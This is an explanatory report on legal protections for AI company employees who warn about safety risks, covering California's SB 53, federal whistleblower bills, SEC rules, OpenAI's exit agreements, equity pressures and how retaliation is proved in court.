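SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that all the harm must also come from a single incident. If a fault in a chatbot led 200 vulnerable users to kill themselves over a year, in separate conversations, the fault would not count as a catastrophic risk. Several of the lawsuits against AI companies concern this kind of repeated, individual harm. A cyberattack that a model carried out on a person's instructions would not count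 either, however large it was.

A covered employee's protection also depends on who the disclosure goes to. The California Legislature listed the attorney general and federal authorities as recipients, but not the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymized yearly report about the employees' warnings. Both the warnings and the companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

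SB 53 probably helps more people through the new duties it created for companies, because section 1102.5 lets any employee in California report a breach of them. LawAI notes that these breaches include a large developer's materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and any failure to follow its own safety framework. An employee may be able to show that a company described a model falsely even if they can't show that the model is catastrophically dangerous.

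New York and Illinois use a lower standard, "substantial and specific danger," which has long applied to US government employees. Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that understaffing was making parks and parkways less safe. The appeals court that heard her case said that whether a danger meets the standard depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It set no minimum number of victims. Chambers eventually got the job back. Government employees can often keep their protection when they talk to the press, but this is much harder for employees of private companies.

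The same standard may already protect some AI workers who don't realize it. Federal contractor laws protect contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the company is listed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all received Defense Department contracts in 2025. A court might still require the danger to be related to the government contract. An engineer working on a military version of a model would then have an easier case than a reviewer of consumer chats.

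### Three disclosures

| Disclosure | California, before a listing | California, after a listing | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer tells a newspaper about a violent user whom the company did not report | Unprotected | Unprotected | Possibly protected in Ireland |
| A researcher tells the SEC that a draft prospectus omits an incident | Dodd-Frank, probably also section 1102.5 | Sarbanes-Oxley as well | The same federal protection in every state |
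| An engineer tells a state attorney general that a lawful model is dangerous | SB 53, if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | The same | New York and Illinois, if the danger is substantial and specific |

**The reviewer and the newspaper.** Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because journalists aren't on its list of people who may receive a report. California's statutes have similar lists. The reviewer also has no violation to report, because no US statute clearly required the company to call the police.

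Federal labor law sometimes protects employees who go to the press together about their working conditions. It is a poor fit for complaints about a product's danger to strangers. Any employee who described OpenAI's June 2025 debate to *The Wall Street Journal* probably risked going without that protection.

The reviewer would be safer going to the police. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaika* (2015), a dental office fired an employee who told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. A California appeals court upheld the verdict in her favor, ruling that section 1102.5 isn't limited to reports of crimes by the employer. By that reasoning, the section could protect a reviewer who reports a user's crime.

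But the reviewer needs reasonable cause to believe that the chats reveal a crime, and describing violence to a chatbot often isn't a crime. The company would also argue that it fired the reviewer for passing on a customer's private messages. A court might not treat the RCMP as a "law enforcement agency" under a California statute, so reporting to the FBI would be safer even when the user is in Canada.

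A reviewer in Dublin would be better protected, because Irish law also covers dangers to any individual's health or safety and allows public disclosure on conditions similar to the directive's. If the reviewer reasonably thought an attack was imminent, going to a newspaper might be lawful, although calling the police would be faster and much easier to defend. The company might break EU law by staying silent. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

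The researcher's report to the SEC is the best protected of the three disclosures. The SEC's whistleblower rules cover a possible violation that "is about to occur," so the researcher doesn't have to wait until someone buys shares based on a misleading prospectus. The rules also protect a researcher who is wrong about the law, as long as the belief was reasonable.

A good letter would identify the incident, quote any passage that the omission makes misleading and explain why investors would care. If the researcher writes only that the company is hiding a safety problem, the company's lawyers can argue that the report had nothing to do with securities law.

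Few researchers get to see a confidential draft, and one who has only heard that the incident is missing has a weaker basis for the belief. Anyone can check once the company publishes its S-1, and Anthropic's employees had 24 days to do so before trading began. A report in that period is also unusually useful because SEC staff can question the company before they let the registration take effect.

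Section 1102.5 probably also applies, since the SEC is a government agency. The company could object that a draft nobody has relied on does not yet violate any law. This objection is more serious if the researcher tells only the company's lawyers, because Dodd-Frank would not apply, and neither would Sarbanes-Oxley before the listing.

An engineer's protection for reporting a danger to California's attorney general depends on the engineer's job and the size of the danger. A member of the team that manages the risk of critical safety incidents is protected when reporting a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. An engineer on the product team with the same evidence may have no protection. Neither engineer would be protected if the model might kill only 20 people. The product engineer could ask a colleague on the safety team to make the report, or look for a breach of the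 company's published framework.

New York would protect the engineer if the danger was substantial and specific. An employee there usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, though not when, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. Illinois has no comparable notice rule and requires only a good-faith belief that such a danger exists.

The report's effect is less certain. LawAI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. That may be too pessimistic, since Attorney General Bonta is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law, which doesn't require a breach of any AI statute. But he brought that case after an attack, and an engineer's warning about a future attack would be harder to take to court.

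### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors, in every state and at private companies as well as listed ones. They could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology;
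- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would protect reports based on a reasonable belief if workers make them to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, but not to the press.

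The engineer would gain the most, because they could be protected even if the model were lawful and the danger well below SB 53's threshold. But they would also have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond properly to the danger, and a company that held three meetings about the model before releasing it would say that it had responded.

Under the bill, the researcher would be protected for telling a manager about the draft prospectus without first writing to the SEC, if a court agreed that the omission was a violation related to AI. The reviewer would still be unprotected for going to the newspaper, but would have a better argument for protection when going to the police, because the bill covers a company's poor response to a danger as well as crimes. Oddly, the bill mentions only violations of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not qualify unless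 it was also a poor response to a specific danger.

In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 22 organizations that support the bill stressed that insiders' disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal." They addressed the letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has to consider the bill before the full Senate does. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 16 June 2026, 13 months after its introduction.

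That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a proposal attached to one can become law without getting through its own committee. Sayidali and colleagues, writing on 20 August, credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already included them. They thought attaching the provisions to the defense bill gave the idea its best chance of a vote, but senators propose many more defense amendments than they vote on. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June contains a long series of them, each "ordered to lie on the table," meaning it waits until the Senate agrees to take it up.

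The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would protect less. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would forbid retaliation against employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. The summary doesn't mention dangers that break no law.

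The draft could also remove protection. For three years it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. General laws, including section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would survive, but SB 53's whistleblower sections might not, because they apply only to frontier developers. A safety researcher in California could then lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law, even though a contractor in Texas could report violations of the new federal rules. Companies might dispute whether a ban on retaliation "targets the development" of a model, which the draft could settle by exempting whistleblower laws.

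The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The House draft bill drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said many observers thought the bill was unlikely to pass the House.

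On 23 July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, developed from the same framework. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), promises audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard, but doesn't mention whistleblowers. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still pending in committee, with no action since the day it was introduced.

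A smaller bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), would protect federal contractors' staff when a government employee orders a reprisal against them. The House debated it in July, and Newsroom America reported that it was on the House floor schedule again on 30 November. The bill could matter to an AI engineer whose complaint embarrasses the agency buying the model.

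Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### How broad should the protection be?

Advocates think even the strongest of these proposals leaves too many ways to keep people quiet. Sayidali and colleagues praise the reasonable-belief standard and the choice to report internally or externally, but say the bills "do not yet capture the full range of pressures" on AI insiders. Some of that pressure comes from contracts and unsold shares.

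LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect external evaluators from retaliation. The Senate bill would protect an evaluator's employee from being fired by the evaluator, but apparently wouldn't stop an AI company from ending its contract with an evaluator that had gone to a regulator. LawAI also objects that SB 53 doesn't protect family members, which matters in the San Francisco area because both spouses often work in AI.

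The main argument against broad protection is that danger is a matter of opinion. If the law protects every employee who loses an argument about whether a model is safe enough to release, managers may hesitate to overrule such employees, or to dismiss a poor performer who has recently emailed a senator with concerns.

The words "substantial and specific" should exclude most of these disputes, and may exclude too much. The test in the Chambers case gives weight to how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, but the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers are uncertain and may be years away. "We are monitoring only 31 of 40 tests of a model that can hack" is specific, but "This line of research could end in human extinction" may not be, even if the researcher is right. Advocates who want the law to protect the second warning might need different wording.

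The Senate bill also covers much more than its supporters' examples suggest. It defines AI to include most software that uses machine learning, and defines an employer to include almost any business that pays someone to work, so it could cover a supermarket that schedules shifts with such software. Critics can fairly ask why Congress should apply a law to the whole economy to deal with a handful of AI developers. A supporter could answer that a hospital's faulty diagnostic system might also kill people.

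Secrecy is a harder problem because a report about a model's ability to design weapons or break into networks may itself be dangerous. The bill would let an employee give such a report to any member of Congress. Limiting these reports to a few offices equipped to handle them would reduce the risk, but it would leave the employee with fewer alternatives if those offices did nothing.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who receives it. If an unfounded newspaper story takes 1% off the value of an $800 billion company, shareholders lose $8 billion, at least until the company can refute the story. An unfounded letter to the SEC or an attorney general takes some officials and lawyers a few days to handle. This difference is a good reason to require more evidence for public disclosures, but it hardly justifies requiring a catastrophe before an engineer can safely write to a regulator.

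The EU's rule on disclosures to the press is a sensible compromise, because it gives the authorities a chance to check the claim first. But a company may list in three weeks, well before the three-month wait ends. An employee who discovered an omission on the day Anthropic published its S-1 would have had to wait until January to speak publicly, two months after investors had bought the shares, unless the employee could point to an imminent danger or expect the authorities to fail.

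## Contracts, share ownership and resignation

An employee may have a legal right to report a danger even if they have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. A clause that no court would enforce can still keep employees quiet, because few of them know it is unenforceable and even fewer want to test it.

Almost everyone who joins an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement, promising not to reveal the company's private information even after leaving. Workers who sign a non-disparagement agreement promise not to criticize the company, even by sharing opinions or repeating embarrassing facts that are already public. Companies usually ask for this promise when someone leaves, often as part of a severance agreement, in which the person gives up certain rights in exchange for pay.

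Under a confidentiality agreement, the engineer who found that nobody was monitoring nine of 40 overnight tests could not tell a reporter about the tests, but could say that the company takes too many risks. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid both.

### Where the law overrides a contract

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using contracts to stop people from contacting the agency. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for certain information connected with the legal representation of a client.

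The rule also applies to private companies, so it protects staff before an IPO. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, for making certain departing employees give up any whistleblower award. These awards are worth 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, so they can matter a lot to someone risking a career.

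Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, used a similar clause. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees signed agreements containing it between 2020 and 2024, and the company agreed to pay $148,000, or roughly $1,000 per agreement. The agreements expressly allowed people to go to the SEC. The agency did not know of anyone who had stayed silent because of the clause, or of any attempt to enforce it, but the wording alone broke the rule.

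Rule 21F-17 doesn't help someone who goes to a newspaper, or whose warning has nothing to do with securities law. Its legal basis can also be challenged. The National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses the argument that Congress never gave the SEC the power to adopt the rule, and cites one New York federal court decision that rejected it. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which may give the next challenger a better chance.

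Trade secret law is more frightening because stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity, in section 1833(b), covers confidentially reporting a suspected violation to an official or a lawyer, as well as court filings made under seal, which the public can't read.

This immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. The U.S. Code requires employers to mention it in any confidentiality agreement with these workers. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from a worker it failed to notify.

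The trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected legal violations, so it doesn't protect a researcher who reports a dangerous but lawful model. Any officials who receive the report must be federal, state or local, which probably excludes the EU's AI Office and the Canadian police. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a restricted folder to get the evidence. It also applies only to trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract.

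### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers that included a non-disparagement clause. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo recalled that anyone who refused would clearly lose their vested (already earned) shares within 60 days.

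Sayidali and colleagues valued Kokotajlo's shares at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that the freedom to speak was worth more, and he refused to sign.

In a Vox article that May, quoted by the software developer Willison, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the agreement forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. This secrecy made the practice hard to challenge, because the people who had signed couldn't warn those who hadn't. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign.

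Altman replied that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop," and that he had not known about the threat. But Business Insider describes incorporation papers from April 2023, published by Vox, that Altman signed for the company that handles employees' shares. The papers gave OpenAI sweeping power over those shares. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for the document.

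OpenAI soon told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and never would. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual. In July 2024, it told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, according to Senator Warren's office. Its employee handbook now allows reports to any government agency.

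OpenAI still controlled when people could sell their shares, because before a listing employees can usually sell only in sales that their employer organizes. Piper reported that when employees objected to the threat against their shares, OpenAI warned that it could exclude them from these sales instead, which could leave them unable to turn their shares into cash. That June, OpenAI reportedly agreed to treat current and former staff alike in future sales.

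Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says the company offered him shares worth close to $1 million, which were about to vest, if he signed the exit papers. He also refused. This was a more ordinary bargain than Kokotajlo's, because OpenAI was offering shares Aschenbrenner hadn't yet earned in exchange for silence, whereas Kokotajlo faced losing pay for work already done.

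Anthropic has also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included them, but denied that the company had ever tied them to vested shares. McCandlish promised that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to:

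- stop banning criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by interfering with people's vested shares;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later admitted testing the model in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Platformer adds that confidentiality agreements may explain why the signatories offered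 so little detail. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning is vague because its author has no specifics or because the author isn't free to publish them.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making a serious error. He thought the letter's proposals would let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they judged it right, which "can be outright dangerous." He argued that AI companies had let staff discuss the risk of catastrophe in public because they trusted staff not to leak, and that companies might stop allowing this if a policy excused leaks.

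The two sides partly agreed. Achiam accepted the need for some whistleblower protection and for public discussion of risk that didn't reveal confidential material. The signatories accepted that people should first use an anonymous internal and regulatory process, once it existed. The two sides disagreed about whether the employee or the company decides that the process has failed. Leaving the decision to employees means the company can't rely on its secrets staying secret, but a company that makes the decision itself can always ask for more time.

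### Why companies want confidentiality

An AI company has good reasons to keep some information private. A leak could help attackers repeat an incident, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from it as easily as a regulator could.

Competitors also want each other's methods. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching staff to obtain its trade secrets, and separately sued an engineer who had planned to move there. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who changed jobs at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Companies have reason to fear theft, but they can also suspect it when employees have merely left.

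Users have an interest in secrecy too. The reviewers who read flagged chats see confessions, fantasies and medical problems. If a reviewer gave a newspaper the chats of a user who seemed dangerous but wasn't, the company could do little to repair the harm.

Confidentiality also makes employees more candid in internal arguments. An engineer who expects only colleagues to read a message may write that a test was badly designed. If the engineer expects the message to appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper, they may raise the problem only in person, and the board will have no record of the warning.

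These reasons justify protecting particular information, but not forbidding a former employee to say that the company is reckless, let alone hiding that the ban exists. The case is harder when nobody can explain a danger without revealing a secret. The employee then needs someone outside the company who can examine the evidence without publishing it, as the letter proposed.

### Did the SEC act against OpenAI?

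In July 2024, people with inside knowledge of OpenAI's agreements sent the SEC's chair a letter to accompany a formal complaint. They alleged that the agreements had no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made people waive whistleblower awards. Senator Grassley said the agreements appeared "to cast a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up," according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

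If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI's terms were stricter than Foot Locker's, which at least let people talk to the SEC. By early December 2026, the SEC had announced no action against OpenAI over them. The agency doesn't normally reveal closed investigations, so it may have looked into the complaint and found too little to act on, or never pursued it. In August 2024, Grassley asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how they had ended.

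Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in 2025. Regulatory Oversight (2026) describes the Foot Locker case of May 2026 as the first under Rule 21F-17 since then, and as a sign that enforcement will continue. One case in more than a year is slow for an agency that reported filing 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026).

The agency generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could act until 2029 on agreements from the spring of 2024. A fine would hardly matter to OpenAI financially. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking the rule, one of the largest such penalties, and the same sum would be about 0.002% of OpenAI's value in March 2026. An order requiring OpenAI to tell every former employee about their rights might have more effect than a fine.

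### What an employee loses by leaving before a listing

Shares can keep employees at a company even if it never threatens them. A grant typically vests over about four years, so someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Vested shares are hard to sell until the company lists, and a lock-up usually delays most sales for several more months.

Suppose an employee received 48,000 shares that vest at 1,000 a month, and has worked for 30 months. The company will list in six months, with a six-month lock-up, and the shares stay at $50 throughout. An employee who leaves now keeps 30,000 vested shares, worth $1.5 million, and forgoes the following before tax:

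| If the employee would otherwise stay until | Shares forgone | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The day of the listing | 6,000 | $300,000 |
| The end of the lock-up | 12,000 | $600,000 |
| The end of the four years | 18,000 | $900,000 |

A new job would make up for some of this. But if the company could also cancel vested shares, as OpenAI threatened in its papers, leaving without signing would cost another $1.5 million.

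If the employee reveals a harm that lowers the share price by 1%, the 30,000 shares lose only $15,000 in value. The risk that the company will cancel the shares or block their sale can therefore do far more to keep an employee silent than the risk of a lower price, unless the news would make the listing fail.

Stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can be harsher. Many companies give departing employees 90 days to use their options. If this employee had 30,000 vested options to buy at $5, buying the shares would cost $150,000. At a 40% tax rate on the $1.35 million paper gain, the employee would also owe $540,000, and might be unable to sell any shares to pay it. Someone without $690,000 in cash may have to stay or lose the options.

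People react differently to this pressure. A former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company told Fortune (2026) about "stressing" over locked-up shares that made up a "huge proportion of my net worth," but suspected that most former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. Altman is unusual in that he owned no shares in OpenAI as of February, according to another Fortune (2026) article. But he has other interests in its success. The Office of Senator Warren noted that his stake in Reddit gained $69 million when Reddit announced a deal with OpenAI.

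### Do companies use shares to buy silence?

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined several hundred US companies accused of misreporting their accounts between the mid-1990s and about 2011. While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations. This pattern is consistent with managers using options to discourage employees from speaking out.

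There are more innocent explanations. Fast-growing companies tend to pay in options, and may also be under more pressure to exaggerate their profits. An inflated share price makes options more attractive to employees, so a company might grant more of them because people want them. And until about 2006, American companies could usually grant options without deducting the cost from their profits. That would have appealed to a company trying to exaggerate its profits, even if no employee knew it was doing so.

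The results are even harder to apply to AI companies, which grant shares to most staff whether or not they have anything to hide. A large grant therefore isn't evidence of concealment, though a sudden special grant to the dozen people who know about an incident would be more suspicious, especially if it came with a new non-disparagement clause.

The effect of bad news also depends on the type of grant, because a fall in the share price reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. If the price falls by 1%, from $50 to $49.50, an option to buy at $48 would yield $1.50 instead of $2 if used at once, a loss of 25%. Employees who joined shortly before a listing and hold options with an exercise price close to the market price would lose the largest percentage from a small piece of bad news.

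### Resigning in protest

An employee can resign in protest without relying on a whistleblower statute, and the money they give up makes their objection more persuasive. Someone who forfeits $900,000 of unvested shares probably believes what they are saying, though they may still be wrong.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. This is a general defense of Anthropic's strategy and doesn't address any decision Coxon might have objected to.

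By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken." *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) says OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim. But Robinson was unusually well placed to compare what OpenAI published with what its staff knew, and the company now has one fewer person who could object to a misleading report.

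On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the 2024 letter, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough skilled people left, the companies would find it harder to build dangerous systems and could no longer cite respected safety researchers on their staff as a reason to trust them. A single resignation has little of this effect, because a company that pays so well can usually hire a replacement.

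The economist Albert Hirschman described a drawback of resignation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, but they would also have been the most likely to fight it from inside.

This could greatly reduce the chance that a hidden harm comes out. Suppose ten people know about one. Three are deeply worried, and each has a 20% chance of revealing it, while the other seven each have a 1% chance. If they act independently, the chance of exposure is about 52%. If the three had resigned before the incident and people like the other seven had replaced them, the chance would be just under 10%. In the earlier example of a company that sold 5% of its shares, those resignations would make silence profitable.

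Employees can stay at a company and still speak publicly about risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade while still working there. But an employee who can voice a general fear like this may not be free to describe a particular incident. The OpenAI employees who used their inside knowledge to warn executives about unmonitored tests say that nothing changed. Employees whose warnings change nothing have less influence to lose by leaving.

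The confidentiality agreement outlasts the job, so a resignation letter also can't safely contain much evidence. It can show the public that an informed person is alarmed, but not exactly why. An employee who knows of a specific unreported harm will therefore usually achieve more by first making a legally protected report to an agency, then resigning if they still want to. Former employees can also report to the SEC and collect an award, but they can report only what they learned before losing access to the company's records.

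## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

An employee who claims they were fired for raising a concern has to convince a court that the company's explanation isn't the whole truth. Companies rarely admit to this kind of retaliation, and some employees who raise concerns really do break the rules. Judges and juries usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as dates, messages and how the company treated other staff.

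### The four elements

Suppose the engineer who found that nobody was monitoring nine of 40 overnight tests complains to a manager, and the company fires them a month later. To win, the engineer has to show that:

1. the complaint was a protected disclosure, which means that both its subject and its recipient fit the statute;
2. the people behind the dismissal knew about the complaint or suspected it;
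3. the company took an adverse action, such as a dismissal, demotion or pay cut;
4. the complaint helped cause that action.

Using an anonymous hotline makes it harder to prove that the company knew who made the report. If managers never learned who sent it, they can't have fired the sender for it. The engineer would need evidence that someone had guessed, such as a message asking who had opened the test logs. California's section 1102.5 helps a little because it also bars employers from punishing someone they believe has made a report or might make one.

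A dismissal is an adverse action, but smaller punishments can also count if they materially affect the job. Excluding a current employee from a share sale might qualify, since it can cost them far more than a lost bonus.

### Who has to prove what

Under many American employment laws, a worker has to prove that the employer would not have fired them if they hadn't complained. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and SB 53, the employee has to show only that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

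California judges tell juries that clear and convincing evidence makes a fact "highly probable." Courts don't attach a percentage to this, but if it means 75%, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Chance that the complaint contributed | Chance that the company would have fired the employee anyway | Result if the employee must prove the complaint was decisive | Result under the contributing-factor test |
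|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | Employee loses | Employee loses |
| 60% | 65% | Employee loses | Employee wins |
| 60% | 90% | Employee loses | Employee loses |
| 80% | 30% | Employee wins | Employee wins |

In the second row, the jury thinks the company would probably have fired the employee anyway. The employee still wins, because the company has to meet a higher standard of proof than "probably."

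In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that an employee has to prove little about the employer's motive. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders at the bank were pressing him to skew it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, then recommended removing him. UBS fired him in February 2012, citing its financial difficulties.

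A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Murray had to prove UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require that proof. A manager can therefore break the law without bearing a grudge, even if they sincerely think the whistleblower would be happier elsewhere. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different flaw in the jury instructions.

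California's Supreme Court settled a similar question in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), holding that an employee suing under section 1102.5 doesn't have to prove that the employer's explanation is false. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes, alleged that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colors so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to PPG's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. Under the court's ruling, Lawson could win even if he had missed his sales targets, as long as his reports contributed to the firing and PPG couldn't clearly show that it would have fired him for poor sales alone.

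Since January 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected complaints, including those under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason. The presumption helps the engineer show that the complaint led to the punishment, but it applies only if the complaint was protected. It also gives employers a reason to delay punishment until the 90 days have passed.

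Employees can still lose when the burden of proof favors them. The law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided. That figure excludes settlements, and Congress has since strengthened the law. But many of those employees lost on legal points, such as whether the law covered them, before anyone weighed the employer's motives. AI workers with a concern about a lawful but dangerous model face the same problem.

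### Deadlines, remedies and arbitration

| Claim | Usual deadline | Main remedies | Can a contract force it into arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days, to the Department of Labor | Job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs, other losses | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Six years | Job back, double lost pay with interest, legal costs | Appeals courts have said yes |
| California section 1102.5 | Three years; one year for a complaint to the state's Labor Commissioner | Job back, lost pay, other damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 | Usually yes |
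| California wrongful discharge | Two years | Lost pay, emotional distress, punitive damages | Usually yes |

The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline is easy to miss because an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If Anthropic fired someone on 1 December 2026, the employee would have until about the end of May 2027. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

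Judges developed the older claim of wrongful discharge for dismissals that violate an important public policy set out in law. Its advantage is that an employee can win punitive damages with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order while a case is under way, which could matter to someone who wants to keep working on safety.

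At an AI company, unvested shares may be worth more than lost salary. The employee in the earlier example leaves after 30 months and gives up $900,000 of unvested shares. If the company fired this person unlawfully, and they earned $300,000 a year and found an equally paid job after six months, they would have lost $150,000 in salary. Dodd-Frank would double that to $300,000. If a court also counted the shares as pay, the doubled total would be $2.1 million. The company would argue that the shares should not count, or that shares granted by the new employer offset the loss.

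Many technology companies make new employees agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which means the case is decided without a jury or a public record. In California, the arbitrator in such a case must be able to award whatever a court could, and the employer must pay any costs that the employee would not have faced in court.

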